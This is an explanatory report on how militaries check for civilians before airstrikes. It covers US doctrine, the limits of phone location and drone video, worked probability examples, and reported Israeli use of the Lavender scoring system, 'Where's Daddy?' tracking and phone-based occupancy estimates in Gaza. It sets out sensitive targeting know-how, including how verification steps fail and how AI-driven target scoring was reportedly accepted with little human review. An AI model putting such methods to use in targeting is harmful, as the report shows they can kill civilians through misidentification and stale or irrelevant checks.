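# Checking for Civilians Before a Strike: Fresh Visual Observation and Reused Targeting Signals

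## What a check before a strike can and cannot show

Armed forces often choose a building as a target days, months or even years before striking it from the air. In the meantime tenants move, relatives come to stay, and an army office may become a clinic. Attackers therefore sometimes make a pre-strike re-check, which takes place after a commander has approved the target and before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

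The re-check can take two forms. In fresh visual observation, the force collects new imagery of the site, usually drone video. In signal reuse, it returns to the source that originally generated or located the target, such as a phone's position or a database entry. An officer who has done either can truthfully report having checked, but may have learned very different things about occupancy, meaning the number of people inside the building at the time of the strike.

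### From nomination to release

Much of the public material on targeting procedure is American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for US forces, divides the work into six phases. A commander sets objectives. Intelligence staff examine possible targets, work out what each one does for the enemy, and nominate some of them for a list. Analysts match weapons to those targets and estimate the effects. They also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which describes the level and extent of the risk to civilians and civilian property for the commander. The commander approves the list, and planners assign aircraft and munitions. Units then plan and fly the missions, and staff assess the damage afterwards.

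The re-check happens during mission planning and execution, a phase the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide into steps called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Crews and analysts detect a possible target, establish what and where it is, keep it under observation, choose a weapon and obtain approval, strike, and look at the result. The steps suit targets that turn up during the current execution period, usually 24 hours. For these targets, the observation and the decision come close together, and one aircraft with a camera and a weapon may do everything from detection to strike. For targets that staff planned in advance, the same steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", and sometimes lead to a change or a cancellation.

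The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US instruction for estimating civilian harm, requires staff to establish positive identification of a target while they develop it and again before they engage it. If they cannot, the estimate stops there. But the definition of positive identification includes electronic systems and biometric devices as well as visual recognition, so a second identification can satisfy the instruction without a new image of the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also acknowledged in 2018 that demand for intelligence collection assets had generally exceeded supply, so a planner cannot count on having a drone over every target.

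Software can considerably shorten the path to a strike. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional, simplified strike that the monitoring group built from technologies now in military use. The army in the story uses a decision-support system, which is software that proposes, ranks or locates targets for a human to approve. The army tracks every phone that enters a marked zone around a disused community centre. One phone sends a text, which translation software renders as "launching soon". Telecoms records tie the SIM card to a 30-year-old man, an algorithm scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Its video shows trucks and four people loading crates. Recognition software classes the people as men of military age by their size and gait. The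 video is the nearest thing in the story to a re-check, but although it is fresh, it does not show whether the man in the telecoms records was the one carrying the phone.

### Three questions

Officers making a re-check may want to know whether the target is still there, who else is there, or whether the site still has the use recorded in the target file. Who else is there matters both for a strike on a named militant and for a strike on a building once listed as a barracks, but the other concerns differ. The militant may have left, whereas the building will almost certainly still be there but may no longer be used as a barracks.

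Confirming one fact about a target does little to confirm others. A man can be at home, as the intelligence predicted, while a dozen relatives sleep in the next rooms. The compound at the recorded coordinates may have the same outline even though it passed to new owners years ago.

The 2015 instruction addresses all three points. Before any engagement, staff must ask whether they have positively identified the target and whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects. They must also ask whether a different weapon or method would spare those people, how many casualties to expect if it would not, and whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Analysts grade the risk as low or high at each of up to five levels. They move to the next level only if the result is high, and they estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth.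 The Joint Chiefs of Staff add, based on operational feedback, that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and international humanitarian law, points out that undue reliance on vague or incorrect analysis can distort the identification of the target, the weighing of civilian harm and the warnings.

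The US method for estimating how many people are around a target has an acknowledged gap. It leaves out unknown civilians in transit, such as those in passing cars or walking down the street, whose presence staff cannot predict with reasonable certainty. For people in buildings, analysts can fall back on population density tables, which give expected numbers for a type of building. These tables cannot show whether a particular house is full on a given night, which requires checking that house with a sensor that can detect the people inside.

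### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that updated the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner's review of these precautions in the *International Review of the Red Cross* treats Article 57 as their primary source and feasibility as their limit. The article does not specify a sensor or an interval between the last look and the strike, so what is feasible depends on the means available. The crew of an armed drone already over a house can easily look again, while a unit with no aircraft free may have to wait or do without a second look. The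 United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it, according to the Wikipedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The International Committee of the Red Cross nonetheless considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds states outside the treaty, and the United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify its targets.

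### What a phone's position reveals

Phone location is an estimate of where a handset is, and it comes from cell towers or from the handset's own GPS receiver.

A phone that is switched on stays in contact with nearby towers so that the network can route calls to it. The phone is somewhere within the coverage of the tower it is using, which may be a few city streets or several kilometres of countryside. An operator can narrow the area by comparing signals at several towers, a method known as triangulation, but the result is still an area. Human Rights Watch, in a 2024 question-and-answer document on the Israeli military's digital tools, judged such data unlikely to give the precise location of a device or the person holding it. It was harder still to locate phones in Gaza because the war had massively damaged the telephone network and people struggled to charge their phones after Israel cut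 the power lines and the only power station ran out of fuel.

GPS locates a phone more precisely. The phone times the arrival of signals from several satellites, converts each delay into a distance, and computes the position that fits all the distances. The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* says smartphones are typically accurate to within 4.9 metres under open sky. A circle of that radius covers about 75 square metres, roughly the floor area of a modest flat. Accuracy worsens near buildings, which block or reflect the signals, and worsens further indoors. Jamming also reduces it. Community Health Maps' *How Accurate is the GPS on my Smart Phone?* (2014) explains that the antenna needs a clear view of the sky, so phones indoors turn to Wi-Fi and cell-network positioning. GPS is therefore at its weakest in showing whether someone is inside a house. Even an accurate position can be misinterpreted,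 because digital maps can mislabel places or misplace street addresses, and a point on a flat map does not show which storey the phone is on.

Human Rights Watch concluded that neither method, on its own, locates a phone accurately enough for a precision attack. Its researchers relied on official statements, press reports, interviews and data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. They did not measure errors in the field, and they could not establish how far officers combined phone data with other intelligence, so their conclusion applies only to phone data used alone. A defender of the practice could argue, with some justification, that an attacker who already has a man's address only needs to know whether he is home, and that a less precise location is enough for that, at least where houses stand well apart.

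The reply does not address the organisation's other objection, that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person. In an emergency people change numbers and devices, often suddenly. They also lend phones, share them within a family, and leave them charging at a neighbour's. A SIM card may be registered to a cousin who bought it years ago.

A phone's position, however exact, shows only where that phone is. Small children don't carry phones, and a grandmother's may have a dead battery. Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used phones both to learn when a targeted man came home and to estimate how many residents had left a neighbourhood. Tracking the man's phone doesn't show whether his family is home, and the neighbourhood estimate can count people as gone when their phones are just not transmitting.

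### What video and satellite images show

Full-motion video is continuous video of a place from an aircraft or drone. It shows people and vehicles in the open and, above all, movement, such as who arrives, who leaves, and whether children play in the yard. A satellite in low orbit takes a still picture as it passes over. Even in the sharpest commercial satellite images, a person seen from above takes up only a few pixels, so these images are a poor way to count people. They are much better for checking the state of a site, because an analyst can compare a new image with an old one and see that a wall has gone up, a gate has moved, or a parade ground has become something else.

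Neither visible-light nor infrared cameras show the inside of an occupied building. Infrared cameras, which most military drones carry, detect heat from surfaces, so an ordinary roof or wall hides the people behind it. Infrared works in the dark, but it shows people as warm shapes, with little indication of age or clothing. Thick cloud blocks both visible light and infrared, though a drone can sometimes fly beneath it. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night, but they show structures and vehicles far more clearly than people. An operator who zooms in on one doorway loses sight of the alley behind the house, and overhangs and courtyard walls hide people even within the frame.

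Analysts mostly infer occupancy from video by counting people in and out. This method depends on the watch starting before people enter and on their moving about while it lasts. A family that went to bed before the drone arrived will not appear. Detection probability, the chance that a sensor shows a person who is present, may therefore depend more on the time of day and the length of the watch than on camera quality.

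Someone also has to interpret the image. A van at a gate may be a delivery van or a military support vehicle, and a blurred image can be read either way.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much each kind of check ought to move an estimate. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual strike.

Suppose analysts think a wanted man is equally likely to be home or away on a given evening. His phone gives a signal at the house with probability 0.95 if he is home and 0.20 if he is away. Over 200 such evenings, he is home on 100, with a signal on 95 of them, and away on 100, with a signal on 20 of them. He is home on 95 of the 115 evenings with a signal, so a single signal raises the estimated probability that he is home from 50% to 83%.

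The same calculation can be done with odds. A signal is 0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75 times as likely if he is home as if he is away, so it multiplies the odds that he is home by 4.75. A second such signal multiplies them by 4.75 again if its errors are independent of the first's. Starting from even odds, the two signals together raise the odds to about 22.6 to 1, or a 96% probability that he is home.

Now suppose that he has lent the phone to a brother, who has it in the house. The second signal is just as certain to appear as it would be if the owner were there, so it multiplies the odds by one, and the estimate stays at 83% however many times the analysts look. A second signal also adds little when a lent phone explains only some of the false signals. If it accounts for three quarters of them and unrelated glitches for the rest, the second signal raises the estimate only to about 86%. Evidence is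 independent in this sense when its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the evidence already held, which is seldom true of two readings of one phone taken a minute apart.

The arithmetic does not show whether 83% would be enough to attack on. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to the habit of treating the required certainty as one particular threshold because, in their view, targeting does not work that way in practice.

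All of this concerns the man. For his family, suppose that the analysts start with a 70% chance that other people are in the house, and that the phone signal is equally likely whether they are in or out. The estimate then stays at 70%, however many times the analysts check the signal. The signal lacks relevance here, because a check bears on a question only if its result would tend to differ with the answer. A phone signal can be good evidence of where its owner is without being evidence of whether his family is home. The assumption of equal likelihood may also be too favorable to the attacker. If the man tends to come home at night, when his family does, the signal is a reason to expect them there. If the signal were twice as likely with the family in, the estimate should rise from 70% to 82%.

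When a visual watch sees nobody, the chance that people are inside depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the watchers see someone at an occupied house. Suppose 70 of 100 houses are occupied and the watchers never report a person who is not there. If the detection probability is 0.9, they see nobody at 7 of the occupied houses and all 30 empty ones, so 7 of those 37 houses (19%) have people inside. If it is 0.1, they see nobody at 63 occupied houses and the same 30 empty ones, so 63 of 93 (68%) have people inside, barely below the 70% expected without a watch. An officer who hears only that "nobody was seen" cannot tell whether the house is probably empty or the watch has revealed almost nothing.

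A longer watch helps if each hour gives a separate chance of seeing someone. If each hour has a 0.1 chance of revealing someone who is there, ten hours without a sighting would lower the 70% to about 45%. But a family that stays indoors because of the bombing goes unseen every hour for the same reason, so the extra hours add little. Video can have the same problem as the lent phone.

The value of a check also depends on its freshness, the time between the observation and the strike. If a good watch has lowered the chance that a house is occupied to 19%, the drone might then leave an hour before the strike. If an empty house has a one-in-four chance of someone coming home during that hour, and nobody leaves an occupied one, the chance of occupancy is back up to 39% by the time of the strike.

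Freshness, independence and relevance vary separately. A phone reading that is ten seconds old is fresh, but it repeats the errors of the previous reading and gives no information about the family. A satellite image from last year may be independent of the database entry and highly relevant to how the building is used, but still be too old to rely on. Drone video of a roof at three in the morning is fresh and independent of the phone, but it is nearly worthless for counting the people under the roof if they are all asleep.

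## Gaza, 2023: homes struck when a phone came home

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking militants and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley and colleagues (2024) disclosed the order in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The order allowed officers to attack an ordinary fighter at home among his relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until he was alone outside.

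In earlier Gaza wars, the Israeli military had generally reserved strikes on homes for senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence of a target's rank, find out where he lived, and confirm in real time that he was home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people, but not for tens of thousands. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, describes how software took over much of this work in the first weeks of the 2023 war.

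The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the systems, whom Abraham does not name. +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's coverage adds no new witnesses. Reporters at The New York Times and The Washington Post did their own interviews, mostly with people who also insisted on anonymity, and some officers may have talked to more than one newspaper. Abraham and Szor's film *‘NAZA’* (2026) presents further testimony. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), so it is not wholly separate from the 2024 investigation. The Israeli military disputes the film's allegations (i24NEWS, *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch*,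 2026).

### Lavender marks a man

Lavender is a decision-support system that searches surveillance data for people who resemble known militants. The officers told Abraham that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a small group of confirmed militants and scores everyone else by how closely their records resemble the militants' records. These include phone locations, call data, payments, drone data and family ties. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

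In *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation (Dwoskin, 2024), three people familiar with the system said a person's score rose for reasons such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number. Changes of address or phone number are a poor clue in wartime, when people who flee their homes get new addresses and often new phones.

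At this stage, nobody had looked at the man's house. The software was comparing patterns of behaviour, and many of the records it used came from phones.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers adopt the lists without reviewing the underlying intelligence, Abraham's sources said. Four of them said the system had marked about 37,000 people. If 10% of those were errors, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though this is a rough estimate because the error rate depends on the score threshold. B., a senior officer, said that superiors kept demanding more targets and that on slow days officers attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold could make a man a target even though no one had learned anything new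 about him. At times it brought in police and civil defence workers.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. In its published reply to the Guardian, the IDF says it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

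The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a lecture given in February 2023 by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The officer described software that learned from known militants and ranked other people by their similarity to them. Staff then set the threshold, and the officer stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Because of the lecture, the evidence for the scoring does not depend on anonymous testimony, which makes it one of the better-supported parts of the story. However, the lecture cannot show how much officers relied on the scores eight months later.

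### The male-voice check

The officers told Abraham that before the military bombed the home of a suspected junior militant, the only check they had to make on Lavender's choice was that the person was male. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list probably meant the software had made a mistake. B. said he listened for whether the voice was male or female. He spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. If the voice was a man's, he had permission to attack, subject to an examination of the expected civilian harm.

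Abraham does not report where the recordings came from, but they were most likely intercepted calls. Israel controls Gaza's telecoms networks, and Kingsley and colleagues found that Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to calls from phones linked to suspects. If so, the check relied on a phone that the military had already attributed to the target.

The check could remove only one kind of error, women marked by mistake. The sample implies about ten mistakes in every 100 people marked. Even if half of those ten were women, removing them would leave five mistakes among 95 people, or about 5%. The real improvement was probably smaller, because B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved men.

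B. said most of the mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The officer heard a male voice and approved the target, and the man now holding the phone was "bombed in his house with his family". B. said this happened often but gave no count, and his claim that it explained most of the mistakes is one officer's judgement. Another source told Abraham that people in Gaza changed phones constantly, lost them, or handed them to a friend or a wife. Listening for a male voice might reveal that a phone had been passed to a wife, but would not help if another man had it.

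A recording can reveal more than the speaker's sex. An officer who knew the target's voice might notice that a stranger was talking, and one who listened for longer might hear a name. But B. also said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. For many of the men on the list, officers probably had no earlier recording to compare.

The IDF told Abraham that its tools were "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination". Incrimination is its term for establishing that someone is a lawful target. It said an intelligence analyst must still independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. If analysts followed that rule, a man's voice could not have been enough to confirm a target, but the officers claim that for junior militants it often was.

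### Where's Daddy? and the marked house

The officers also entered names from Lavender into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?" Israeli surveillance systems had linked each person to a family house. When the software located a man at his house, it alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source told Abraham that officers copied whole lists into the system and waited to see whom they could kill. Another said that one day he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

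Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, though it could not confirm other technical details. Citing media reports, it says the tool relies on mobile phone location. An alert to an officer that the man seems to be home therefore probably reuses the signal from the phone that the military has already attributed to him.

Suppose a militant goes into a tunnel and leaves his phone with the brother who shares his house. The records that produced the militant's score are still attached to the phone number. An officer listening to a call hears a man's voice. When the brother comes home in the evening, the software reports that the target has arrived. The score, the voice and the alert agree only because each depends on the assumption that the militant still has his phone. As with the lent phone in the earlier probability example, their agreement adds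 little evidence that he is home.

None of this involved looking at the house or finding out who else was in it. Other people were more likely to be there because the strikes usually came at night, when whole families were at home. A., an intelligence officer, said that the military bombed militants in their homes as a first option because it was much easier, and that the system was built to look for them there.

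Officers had to consider civilians before a strike. Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks there was a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled a limit of 15 that dropped to five after a week and later rose again. When the limit was five, he said, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. During the first week, though, they had not really counted the people in each house, because they couldn't tell who was there. According to Abraham's sources, later estimates of how many people were home came largely from phone use across the neighbourhood, and nobody watched the houses to check those estimates.

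A warning would have given both the family and the target a chance to leave. Before Israel bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and the military dropped a small projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a fighter jet struck his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, his brother told Kingsley and colleagues. They do not report how the military located him that evening.

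Abraham also cites United Nations figures for the first month of the war, when 6,120 of the dead, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. The figures fit the officers' description of a policy of bombing men at home, but they don't show how the military chose any particular house. A single strike on a tunnel or weapons store could also kill several members of a family.

The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that its procedures require assessing each target individually for military advantage and expected harm to civilians, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It says commanders judge this on the information available before the strike, using various assessment methods and intelligence sources. The IDF also says that Hamas places its operatives and weapons among civilians and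 uses civilians as human shields. Abraham's six sources partly agreed, describing tunnels that ran under schools and hospitals. Several added that, in the systematic strikes on suspected militants, the military routinely hit family homes where nobody was conducting military activity.

### The hours after the alert

There was a delay between an alert from Where's Daddy? and the strike. B. said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses officers had marked. Unless somebody checked again, some of those strikes must have relied on alerts that were hours old.

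One source told Abraham that officers sometimes double-checked the target's location, and sometimes went ahead, reasoning that he had been in the house within the last few hours. By then he might have gone elsewhere to sleep, perhaps underground. Another source said that he had taken part in many attacks on houses when the target was out, and "you killed a family for no reason". Three sources said they had witnessed a strike of this kind, in which nobody had verified in real time that the man was there.

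One officer said his unit understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and that the air force bombed his house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved with his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the house the air force bombed.

A second reading of the phone at 2:55 a.m. could have prevented that strike if the man had taken his phone with him. It would not have revealed the two families, because the software was not tracking them. If the man had stayed, the reading would have been correct and the strike would presumably have gone ahead with the same people in the building.

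Nobody outside the military knows how often the target was absent, and the officers may not know either. In earlier wars, after a strike on a named person, intelligence staff checked whether they had killed him and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this step for junior militants to save time. Officers heard from the air force whether the building had blown up, then moved on to the next name. Without the follow-up, they could not learn how often they had bombed the wrong house because of an old alert.

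### The money changer strike

In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. During the war, the military had widened its definition of a target to include money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, and one intelligence unit looked for civilians who provided financial services to militant groups. An official familiar with the attack told Kingsley and colleagues that the strike came seven hours after intelligence officers last checked where the man was and who was with him. The strike killed two women. The money changer had already left and survived, according to the official and a second person familiar with the incident, both of whom spoke anonymously. Kingsley and colleagues do not name the women or report how officers made the last check.

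One fault was the age of the check. If a man at home had a one-in-ten chance of leaving each hour, and did not return, the chance that he was still there after seven hours would be only 48%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the chance would fall steeply at any plausible rate. A new reading of the money changer's phone just before the strike would probably have shown that he had gone, as long as he was carrying it. If he had left it behind, the reading would still have placed him in the house.

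The other fault concerns what a check could detect. The officers had apparently tried to find out who was with the money changer, so they were not relying on his position alone. It is unclear whether the two women were there at the time. If they arrived during the next seven hours, only a later look at the house's occupants could have revealed them. A new phone reading could have saved them only if the money changer had left home, by showing that there was no longer any reason to strike.

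The women may also have already been there, and the officers may have known it. Under an order of 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. If that rule covered the money changer, two women were well below the limit. An accurate count would not necessarily have stopped the attack, though commanders still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. The money changer's absence should have stopped it, because there was no military advantage to weigh against the women's lives.

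The delay was not unusually long. Eight officers told Kingsley and colleagues that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike because there were so many attacks.

### Different units, different checks

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) sets out the procedure that all IDF units are supposed to follow. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander other than the person who identified the target then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The analyst may consult the Lavender database, but no one may be treated as a target solely because he is listed in it. Once a target is approved, the procedures require feasible precautions and a separate proportionality assessment for each strike, and they forbid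 approving strikes by category. When the IDF updated the document in October 2026, it kept its position that reports of autonomous target selection are false.

These rules set out how staff should work, and officers may have broken them. The IDF does not mention Where's Daddy? in this document or in its reply to the Guardian, and in neither does it say how recent a target's last known location must be when an aircraft releases its weapon. Even if an analyst carefully verified that a man belonged to Hamas, the air force could still bomb his house seven hours after he had left it.

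At least eight officers told Kingsley and colleagues that the amount of verification varied by unit. In one common method, software compared a phone's position with its owner's home address. If the two roughly matched, it recorded the owner's calls, and soldiers listened to work out whether they had found the wanted man. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his own part in Hamas's military wing. This check still relied on his phone, but it was much more demanding than listening for a male voice, and soldiers would be unlikely to mistake a brother with no connection to Hamas for him. Three officers said other units required only that the man be listed in Lavender. The military denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

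The Washington Post found a similar spread in vetting times, from three minutes to five hours per recommended target. Two people familiar with the work said that before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the military cut the requirement to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which supports the account B. gave to +972.

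The same soldier said the military also checked visually, by obtaining real-time photographs of people inside their homes and comparing their faces with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. He would not disclose how the military obtained the photographs. The matches seemed accurate. Because such a photograph shows the person, it can reveal that a target has lent his phone to someone else. It does not show whether the man is still an active member of Hamas, which worried some of the soldiers. Some of the people in the pictures may have been relatives, and the soldier said that commanders accepted that they would die too.

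In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence institute, writes that targeting procedures are believed to differ across sectors and commanders. It is therefore unsafe to treat either the strictest or the loosest unit as typical. Sylvia adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

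### Seconds or hours

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt the best-known detail of the 2024 account, that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they call early reports of this "likely incorrect". They believe the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The paper studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on advice from software. Its survey of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point found them less prone to this bias than a comparable sample of the public.

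For this they cite only the Washington Post investigation, which partly supports it. A review of up to five hours is much more than a glance, and even the shortest vetting time in the range, three minutes, is nine times B.'s 20 seconds. But the Post also reported periods when soldiers checked only the target's sex, or checked nothing at all. The survey can't resolve this because its participants were American cadets doing a hypothetical task, not Israeli analysts under pressure to produce targets.

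The two accounts also partly describe different things. B. spent the 20 seconds checking the person Lavender had marked. The whole decision to strike took longer because it also involved examining civilian harm, choosing a weapon and waiting for an aircraft. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, nonetheless writes that officers could approve targets in seconds.

Sylvia regards the number of targets as evidence that people did not analyse each one thoroughly. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or almost 430 a day. But the Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had more than five working hours for every target struck. The true figure was lower, because they had other duties and must have vetted many names that never led to a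 strike. Still, the overall pace is compatible with hurried checks in some units and careful ones in others, as the officers described.

More time would not have corrected every mistake. An analyst could spend five hours on a man's call records and still not learn that his brother had recently started carrying the phone.

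## Gaza, 2023 to 2025: estimating empty homes from phone use

An officer who believed he had found a militant at home had to estimate how many other people a bomb would kill. In the first months of the war, officers routinely made that estimate without looking at the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley and colleagues that officers used a simple statistical model to infer the number of people in a house from phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood.

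### From phones to people

The phone data appear to come from a system for tracking an evacuation. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. According to Human Rights Watch, journalists who visited the army's southern headquarters in Beersheba saw a map that divided Gaza into 620 sections and coloured each one by the share of its residents who had left. The system reportedly tracked more than a million phones, an average of roughly 1,700 per section. Officers told the journalists that the military used the map to help decide what it could do in an area and which weapons to use.

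Most of the 620 sectors were the size of a few city blocks. The military counted the working phones in each from the signals reaching cell towers, compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, and so estimated the share of residents who remained. Officers then typically assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

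**expected occupants = prewar residents of the building × (phones working in the sector now ÷ phones working there before the war)**

The fraction in brackets is the share of residents presumed to remain, which is one minus the departure rate. The military's version may include further adjustments. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, a June 2025 investigation with Local Call, gives the example of a house where ten people lived before the war. If the software estimates that 80% of the area's residents have left, it reports two people in the house.

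Only the number of prewar residents concerns the building itself, and that number may be very old. Data that the Israeli military apparently put online by mistake included population figures for all 620 blocks, which Human Rights Watch found consistent with a ten-year-old census. The files also recorded population movements, the number of attacks on each block, and troop positions matching those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the files. If the estimates started from those population figures, and the population had grown by 2% a year since the census, the age of the figures alone would have made the estimates about 18% too low.

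Some estimates may have used more than phone data. Two people told The Washington Post that software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage to count the civilians in an area. The footage would still have missed anyone indoors.

### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a residential street in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military told Kingsley and colleagues that it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. The strike hit a three-storey house where 16 members of the extended Malaka family had lived before the war, and dozens of relatives had since moved in. Two surviving brothers, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, said that 52 people were crammed into the bottom two floors when it hit. They were aged two to 64. The brothers counted at least 42 dead.

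The brothers drew a family tree with everyone's name and background, and supplied photographs of many. Official records do not confirm the total. Hazem Malaka said most of the bodies remained under the rubble and never reached the hospital that registers deaths. The count therefore depends on two survivors' testimony, but it is detailed enough for others to check.

Kingsley and colleagues do not give the military's estimate for the house, but they reason that the model would have predicted only a handful of people because most of Zeitoun's residents had left. At an assumed departure rate of 80%, the formula gives 16 × 0.20 = 3.2 people, while the house held about 16 times that many.

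Even with a more accurate departure rate, the estimate would have been too low. If every phone in Zeitoun had still been working, the formula would have given 16, less than a third of the people inside, because it has no term for relatives who move in. Its estimate can exceed the prewar figure only when the whole sector has more working phones than before the war, and people were leaving Zeitoun.

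The difference affected who could approve the strike. Israeli military protocols set four levels of civilian risk, which allow no deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. The highest became the standard on 7 October. An estimate of three deaths falls in the second-lowest level, and even an estimate of 16 is within the standard limit. An estimate of 42 would have been more than double what mid-ranking officers could approve under that day's order. Senior commanders might still have authorised the strike, as they occasionally did when the target was a Hamas leader, but they would have had the much higher estimate when they decided.

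Phone reception failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. If the military had given the model a reading taken during the outage, it would have counted no working phones and estimated that every building in the sector was empty. Officers may have noticed the failure and used an earlier reading, which would have been hours old. Kingsley and colleagues point out that tracing the phones of the building's prewar residents one by one could also have suggested that nobody was there.

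During an outage, a phone shows no activity whether the house is crowded or empty, so its inactivity should not change the occupancy estimate. The formula instead counts it as a sign that people have left. The same outage delayed news of the strike, and the first reports emerged only when service returned three days later.

### Errors that mostly run one way

The model assumes that people who stay behind keep their phones working, but power cuts in Gaza often made that impossible. A network failure is the extreme case of this problem. Suppose that half of a neighbourhood's residents remain, but only 40% of their phones have both power and a signal. The towers would register 20% of the prewar number of phones, so the model's estimate would be that 80% of the people had left. A house that once held ten people would now hold five on average, but the estimate would be two.

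The people who remain may also own fewer phones. Muhammad Shehada, a Gazan political analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, told +972 Magazine that no neighbourhood had fully evacuated. Those left behind included elderly and disabled people, pregnant women, and orphans who had no one to help them leave. A phone count would tend to miss many of them, especially the children.

Cell towers locate phones only roughly, so a phone that seems to be in one sector may be in the next. This can make one sector look emptier than it is and its neighbour look fuller.

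Three officers told Kingsley and colleagues that the model also did not account for people gathering in large groups during a war. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten residents each, 800 people leave, and the remaining 200 crowd into five houses. The model estimates two people per house, which gives the correct total for the sector but is wrong for every house, because 95 are empty and five hold 40 people each.

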